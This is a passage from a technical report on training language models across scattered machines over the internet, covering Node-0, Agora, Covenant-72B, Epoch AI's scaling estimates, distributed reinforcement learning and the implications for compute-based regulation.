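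Pluralis calls the compression lossless, which is true of the transfer, but the restriction still limits which weights the model can learn. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that this does little harm because projection matrices become close to low-rank during ordinary training, meaning that a few patterns account for most of their content. They also let the shared patterns change slowly during training. In their experiments, models with billions of parameters learned as well with 80 Mbit/s connections as with 100 Gbit/s ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its layers spread over four regions also matched its data-centre baseline.

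To make training more stable, Pluralis gave Node-0 an architecture similar to that of OLMo 2, an open language model, in which each layer's output goes through a final normalization. The normalization multiplied each of the d numbers by its own learned factor, so the output was no longer a combination of the shared patterns and the compression was no longer exact. Pluralis restored exact compression by setting all the factors to the same constant, which had little or no effect on training in its tests.

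### Averaging with unreliable workers

Workers at the same stage also had to average their gradients. The gradient of a single layer was about 800 megabytes, which would take more than a minute to send at 100 Mbit/s. Hivemind already included PowerSGD, a compression method that approximates an m × n matrix by the product of an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix. Workers then send (m + n)r numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 32, that is about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a 64-fold reduction. Node-0 used the same compression ratio, reducing the 800 megabytes to 12.5.

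PowerSGD also records the error of each approximation and adds it to the next gradient, so the missing information is only delayed. In Hivemind's version, a worker updated this record even when the exchange had failed. Pluralis added a backup copy of the record. The worker updated the backup only if both parts of the exchange succeeded, and restored the record from it if either failed.

Pluralis replaced Moshpit SGD with a butterfly all-reduce, in which all of a stage's workers average in a single exchange. Moshpit's several rounds of averaging were too slow, and Snewin reports that it assumed stages of perhaps 50 to 100 workers. Node-0's stages had far fewer, so workers often failed to form groups and average correctly. Pluralis designed its all-reduce so that if one worker drops out, the others finish with a partial average.

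Suppose workers A, B and C are each averaging a third of the gradient when B drops out. A and C finish averaging their thirds but have to use their own unaveraged values for B's third, so their weights begin to differ. If worker D joins too late for the exchange, it updates its weights using only its own gradient and drifts further from the others.

Such failures were common in the public run. In some cases, a worker could average with only 10% of its peers. Pluralis chose not to retry failed exchanges, because retrying would have delayed training too often, and corrected the drift afterwards. Every five gradient steps, workers used a method called SPARTA to average a small part of their weights directly. Node-0 removed any worker that failed two exchanges in a row.

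### Routing and joining

In SWARM's original code, a new worker went to the front of each trainer's queue so the trainer could quickly measure the worker's speed. During the Node-0 run, slow machines kept joining and leaving, and each arrival took work away from faster machines. Pluralis moved new workers to the back of the queue, and their arrival no longer reduced overall throughput.

The DHT became another bottleneck because workers from all stages shared it. Pluralis ran more DHT instances on the trainers and gave each stage its own DHT.

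New workers had to download 2.4 gigabytes of weights and optimizer data for each layer, which takes more than three minutes at 100 Mbit/s. To keep these downloads from interfering with the averaging, Pluralis let them start only while a stage was processing the first 10% of a batch. A worker could join with weights up to five updates old, but if its download took longer than five updates, it had to start again.

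### The public run

The run lasted more than three weeks and had 303 active participants, many with connections slower than 100 Mbit/s. The model trained on 36 billion tokens and reached a loss of 2.75, close to the curve of a centralized baseline. Because Pluralis did not control the participants, this was a much harder test of SWARM's design than the original experiments. The run is good evidence that the system works, but it is weak evidence about the quality of a fully trained model because it used only about five tokens per parameter, compared with 100 for INTELLECT-1.

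Node-0 also had little protection against malicious participants. A worker could save effort by sending random numbers instead of real gradients, and the system checked only that participants were running the correct code. Snewin calls this a "weak form of verification" and suggests that later versions should verify each stage's work and use training methods that tolerate some false contributions. Nous had not solved the problem for Psyche either. Nous has several machines repeat the same work, but honest machines also produce slightly different results, so it is hard to decide how much difference to allow.

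### Less waiting in SWARM

Two other projects from 2025 tried to reduce the time SWARM's workers spend synchronizing. *DiLoCo-SWARM* (Senghaas, 2025), a student project at the Swiss university EPFL, combined SWARM's pipeline with DiLoCo's inner and outer steps. Prime Intellect provided computing power and advice. Senghaas used SWARM's design but wrote new code in PyTorch instead of reusing its software.

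The main test used a model with about 180 million parameters, divided into two stages with four workers each. Synchronizing every 50 steps gave a perplexity of 30.15, compared with 30.22 for SWARM with synchronization at every step. Synchronizing every 10 steps gave 27.95, well below the baseline, which suggests that the baseline's settings were not optimal. All eight GPUs were in one server, so the test did not cover slow or unreliable connections.

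Total traffic fell only moderately because DiLoCo reduces gradient traffic but not activation traffic. Senghaas calculated that gradients account for 7.7% of SWARM's traffic in a model of this size and 83.6% in one the size of GPT-3. Synchronizing 50 times less often would therefore cut total traffic by about 8% in the small model and 82% in the large one. Compressing the activations, as Pluralis does, would make gradients a larger share of the total at any model size.

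At Pluralis, Zuo and Avraham (2025) modified SWARM, still running on Hivemind, so that workers could update their weights without waiting for one another, and described the method in *SWARM Parallel with Asynchronous Updates*. The difficulty is that weights may then change several times between a batch's forward pass and the arrival of its gradient. In a simple pipeline that updates after every microbatch, the gradient at stage i of P arrives P − i updates late. With eight stages, the delay is seven updates at the first stage and none at the last.

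Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization*, give the full method for correcting this. The next weights are

w<sub>t+1</sub> = w<sub>t</sub> + γ(w<sub>t</sub> − w<sub>t−1</sub>) − η(1 − γ)g

where g is the late gradient and η is the learning rate. The middle term repeats most of the previous move. The team set γ to 0.99, so each new gradient has little influence and the weights change direction slowly. The previous move is then a good guide to where the weights will be when the next gradient arrives, and the worker computes that gradient at a point shifted in the same direction.

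In Zuo and Avraham's tests on WikiText, the corrected version of SWARM cut training time by up to 45.9%. It also performed better than the other versions when they delayed one worker per stage by half a second or a second. Ajanthan and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with the method and got a better result than with synchronous training. Their proof that the method converges assumes a constant delay and a convex error function, in which any local minimum is also the global minimum. Neural networks' error functions are not convex, so the support for using the method on language models comes from the experiments.

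Node-0's successor, Agora, trains asynchronously, unlike Node-0. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes its training scheme as "closest to SWARM parallelism", although workers no longer average their gradients. Each worker updates its own weights, and every 20 steps the workers at a stage average 5% of their weights in the background, choosing a different 5% each time. Agora also gives Pluralis a larger role. Only the company's own machines compute the averages and host the first and last stages, and a central service assigns new workers to stages, whereas SWARM workers moved between stages by themselves.

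## How far training over the internet had scaled by December 2026

Pluralis-8B, the first large model trained on Agora, took about 16 times as much computation as Node-0 had eight months earlier. Covenant-72B, reported in March 2026, appears to be the largest training run over the internet so far. It took about 18 times as much computation as Pluralis-8B and eight times as much as INTELLECT-1.

The table lists the main runs. FLOP is the total number of arithmetic operations, roughly six per parameter per token (two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass). *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of Consilience and Covenant-72B, and Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists that company's runs.

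| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who could join | Parallelism | Hivemind or SWARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sahajBERT, 2021 | 17 million | – | – | Approved volunteers | Data | Hivemind |
| SWARM experiment, 2023 | 1 billion | – | – | Only the team's rented machines | Pipeline and data | Both |
| OpenDiLoCo, 2024 | 1.1 billion | – | – | Only the team's rented machines | Data | Hivemind |
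| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors | Data | Neither |
| Nous 15B, 2024 | 15 billion | – | – | Partner companies | Data | Neither |
| Node-0, 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Anyone | Pipeline and data | Both |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors | Data | Neither |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200 GPUs | Data | Neither |
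| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone | Pipeline and data | SWARM's design |
| Pluralis-13B, 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Anyone | Pipeline and data | SWARM's design |

Two models with more parameters are omitted because they trained only briefly. The start-up Macrocosmos used pipeline parallelism to split Orion-100B across workers. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, the model processed about 9,000 tokens per second, and the company stopped after 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At that speed, training on 2 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, would take seven years. DiLoCoX-107B trained for 4,000 steps on a small collection of text, over a simulated 1 Gbit/s connection. 0G describes that run as a proof of concept.

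### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI trained its model with SparseLoCo, which combines DiLoCo's inner and outer steps with much stronger compression. Each worker took 30 inner steps alone in a fixed window of 20 minutes, then compressed its pseudo-gradient:

1. The worker cut the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and kept the 64 largest in each block.
2. It sent each of these as a 2-bit value and a 12-bit position. A block then took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072 at 32 bits per number, a 146-fold reduction.
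3. It saved whatever it had not sent, multiplied that by 0.95 and added it to the next pseudo-gradient.

Workers uploaded their results to Cloudflare's online storage and downloaded one another's, so they needed no direct connections. They then averaged the pseudo-gradients and subtracted the average from the shared weights, without DiLoCo's momentum.

Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds per round, giving a compute utilization of 94.5%, with each worker limited to downloading at 500 Mbit/s and uploading at 110 Mbit/s. These figures are hard to reconcile. A compressed pseudo-gradient for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, and each worker had to download 19 of them in a full round. That takes ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s, which would lower utilization to about 67%. Finishing in 70 seconds would require more than 4 Gbit/s, a speed common in data centres but not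 in homes.

Covenant AI also had to guard against cheating by participants, a problem Node-0 had largely left open. Its system, Gauntlet, paid participants through the Bittensor blockchain. In each round, a validator tested a sample of the contributions by measuring the model's error on a small amount of data before and after applying each one. It also checked whether each contribution helped more on the data assigned to that worker than on other data. If it did not, the worker received a negative score, because it might have copied someone else's result. The system scaled down unusually large contributions so that no single worker could dominate the average.

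The run had at least 70 participants in total. On average, 24.4 workers submitted a pseudo-gradient in each round and the validator accepted 16.9, with a maximum of 20. Participation was lower than the team had planned, so it had to extend the training schedule partway through.

Lidin and colleagues tested the finished model against others without giving any of them example answers, so INTELLECT-1 scores lower here than in Prime Intellect's own tests. All scores are percentages.

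| Model | Trained | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| LLM360 K2, 65 billion parameters | In a data centre | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | In a data centre | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |
| Consilience, 40 billion parameters | Over the internet | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 | 31.1 |
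| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 |

Covenant-72B matched LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, with a little over half as much computation. It also had newer training data, including a final phase with instructions, mathematics and code, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training method. Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test.

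### Who supplied the computing power

Anyone could join Covenant-72B without approval, but each worker had to hold the whole model, which takes about 1,150 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. *Orion-100B*, from the rival company Macrocosmos, puts the cost of the eight B200s in each worker at about $50 an hour and argues that "almost no one can join". It adds that one such worker could in principle train the model alone, but more slowly, and that adding workers beyond a couple of dozen helps little. Macrocosmos has an interest in promoting pipeline parallelism, but its point about cost is sound, since keeping 17 workers running at that price costs about $850 an hour.

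Pluralis avoids this barrier by giving each worker only part of the model. For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues report using 330 contributed machines, most with consumer GPUs, over 40 days. Workers joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second and, per unit of computing power, was 63% as fast as a server with eight H100s. In smaller tests, training tolerated workers that differed tenfold in speed, but results got worse when fewer than about 85% of workers took part in the averaging.

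These volunteers supplied only 8% of the computing power, and Pluralis itself supplied the other 92%, according to a snapshot of the run's dashboard in May 2026. Pluralis-8B is therefore good evidence that a training run can tolerate unreliable home computers, but weak evidence that it can depend mainly on them. CrowdGPT, a volunteer project from December 2026, is a newer attempt to train a model with the public's help.

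### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI reviewed more than 100 papers to estimate how far training over the internet could go. Ryabinin was among those who commented on the analysis. Epoch calculated that the computation used in such projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The annual figure assumes about four and a half years of growth; over five full years, it would be 14-fold. The largest runs still used about 1,000 times less computation than those for leading models such as xAI's Grok 4.

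Epoch did not expect bandwidth to be the limit, although training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years with ordinary data parallelism over a 60 Mbit/s home connection. INTELLECT-1 had reduced traffic in only two ways, by synchronizing infrequently and by sending 8-bit numbers. Epoch estimated that sending only a quarter of the numbers, at 4 bits each, would allow a model eight times as large over the same connections. Since a larger model needs proportionally more training data, such a run would use 64 times the computation. Sending data while the workers compute could double the model's size again. Together these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though nobody has tested the full combination at scale.

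Gathering enough computing power is harder. The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s, and even the largest data centres held less than 2% of that, so there was plenty of hardware outside any single site. To judge how much of it a project could attract, Epoch used two comparisons:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. In 100 days, a network of that speed could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4's.
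- Bitcoin's network consists of about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin pays its participants, so this comparison assumes that a training network could offer a similar return.

From these, Epoch concluded that runs could grow 50-fold to 5,000-fold, and that the current pace could last three to six years. The second estimate does not follow from the first, because at 20-fold a year, growth of 50-fold takes 16 months and 5,000-fold takes less than three years.

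This correction does not change Epoch's broader conclusion that these projects were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Frontier runs were growing fivefold a year, so training over the internet was closing the gap by a factor of four each year and would need about five and a half years to catch up. By then it would have grown 14 million-fold, far more than either comparison allows.

Growth in 2026 fell well short of the trend. Another 20-fold increase from Consilience would have produced a run of at least 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December. Covenant-72B used only 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, and the later runs by Pluralis were much smaller. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the gap between frontier runs and the largest decentralized run widened during 2026 from about 1,000-fold to about 3,000-fold.

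In August 2026, Marin, an open research project with only ten full-time staff, began training a model by conventional means. The model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) describes a plan to train it on 18 trillion tokens over about three months. That would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the total for Covenant-72B.

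Epoch may also have overestimated the speed of Covenant AI's network. It estimated 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which would make a leading data centre about 300 times as fast. The batch sizes and round times in Lidin and colleagues' final report imply about 157,000 tokens per second, or 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would make the data centre more than 4,000 times as fast.

### The cost in quality

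Training over the internet can also use computation less efficiently. Epoch estimated that going from one DiLoCo worker to eight wastes a third of the computation. If every further eightfold increase wastes the same share, a run with 10,000 workers would need six times as much computation as a conventional one. This is a rough guess, because Google's tests stopped at eight workers. Epoch also compared INTELLECT-1 with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventional model from the same period trained with a similar amount of computation. Their overall scores were similar, which suggests that INTELLECT-1's loss of efficiency was modest.

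Pretraining error may not reflect all the drawbacks of DiLoCo. In a 2025 experiment with nanochat, a small open-source program for building a chatbot from scratch, a model pretrained with DiLoCo did worse after later training. Such a weakness would matter in practice because developers normally train a model further before releasing it. But nanochat models are tiny, and the effect may not carry over to large ones.

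In other comparisons, the decentralized method did better. Nous Research trained its model Hermes 4.3 twice, once conventionally and once with DisTrO on 24 Psyche workers, and the Psyche version did better on a set of tests. Nous had seen similar results in earlier runs. Hermes models start from another developer's pretrained model, so this comparison covers only training after pretraining. Lidin and colleagues report that SparseLoCo beat AdamW on some benchmarks in small experiments with the same data. Both groups were testing their own methods. Nobody has published a comparison between pretraining over the internet at the scale of Covenant-72B and pretraining the same model on the same data in a single data centre.

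### The turn to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Developers now use this method widely to improve a pretrained model's reasoning. Generating the answers takes much of the computation, and scattered machines can do it well because they don't have to exchange gradients. Each machine downloads the current model and sends back text. An answer of 10,000 tokens is only tens of kilobytes, and a machine that drops out loses only its own unfinished answers.

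The model on each machine can also be slightly out of date. Epoch describes systems in which the answers come from a version two to five updates old, so machines can keep generating answers while they receive new weights.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2 in 2025. More than 800 workers generated answers to improve QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The software compared several answers to the same problem and discarded any group in which all did equally well, because such a group gave no basis for preferring one answer over another. This meant generating more answers for each update, and the scattered machines did four times as much computation as those that updated the model. Epoch called it the largest reinforcement learning run of this kind.

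Prime Intellect went back to a single site to train the larger INTELLECT-3, instead of using its distributed network. Epoch still saw the run as a step towards bigger distributed ones, because it used the same asynchronous method.

Smaller projects have continued, such as Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, in which Apple computers in different places generate answers while one B200 trains a model with 8.3 billion parameters. The difficulty is sending the Macs about 9 gigabytes of new weights every several minutes. A Mac with a 100 Mbit/s connection would need 12 minutes to download them in full, by which time its answers would come from an old version of the model. Pluralis therefore sends only the changes to the weights.

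### Multi-site training

Large companies also train models across several sites. Microsoft, Google and others are building data centres that draw about a gigawatt each and connecting them with their own fibre-optic cables. Finding 10 gigawatts of power in one location is difficult, so a company can instead divide a training run among ten sites. Unlike training over the internet, this doesn't involve strangers' computers or home connections, because the company owns all the machines and cables.

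Bandwidth is a bigger obstacle than distance. In November 2026, the company Core Automation trained a model of about 32 billion parameters at sites about 9,000 miles apart, connected by a 25 Gbit/s link. At 16 bits per number, one set of gradients for this model is 64 gigabytes. That link can carry it in about 20 seconds, while a 100 Mbit/s home connection would need 85 minutes. Progress in multi-site training is therefore weak evidence that volunteers or small companies could train a similar model over the internet.

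### Rules that depend on large data centres

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on governments being able to see where developers train the most powerful models. A large data centre is easy to find, and so is a group of them on a dedicated network. If thousands of owners could pool small amounts of hardware to train an equally powerful model, this kind of monitoring would not detect it.

Epoch expects the largest models to stay in the data centres of a few companies, where governments can monitor them. But it also points out that rules enforced through large data centres cannot control models small enough to train over the internet, and the maximum size of such models is rising. A network as fast as Folding@home could already train a model on the scale of GPT-4.

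The runs of 2026 do not support the claim by the investor Brukhman (2026), in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, that decentralized networks are closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) claims more cautiously that progress "may be more advanced than many researchers are aware". It proposes a design in which no participant could obtain the complete weights, which would prevent anyone from leaking the model but also prevent a regulator from seizing a copy.

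People also disagree about whether wider access would be dangerous. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* acknowledged in 2024 that a single party might be unable to stop a model that many people train together. It argued that open participation and shared control would still make AI safer than leaving it to a few companies. That depends on the participants agreeing to stop when a model proves dangerous, and no run so far has tested whether they would.

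For now, regulators would have little trouble finding the largest runs. Each Covenant-72B worker needed a server with eight data-centre GPUs. The workers registered on a public blockchain and exchanged results through one company's storage service. Pluralis-8B included many home computers, which would be harder to trace, but most of its computing power came from Pluralis's own machines.
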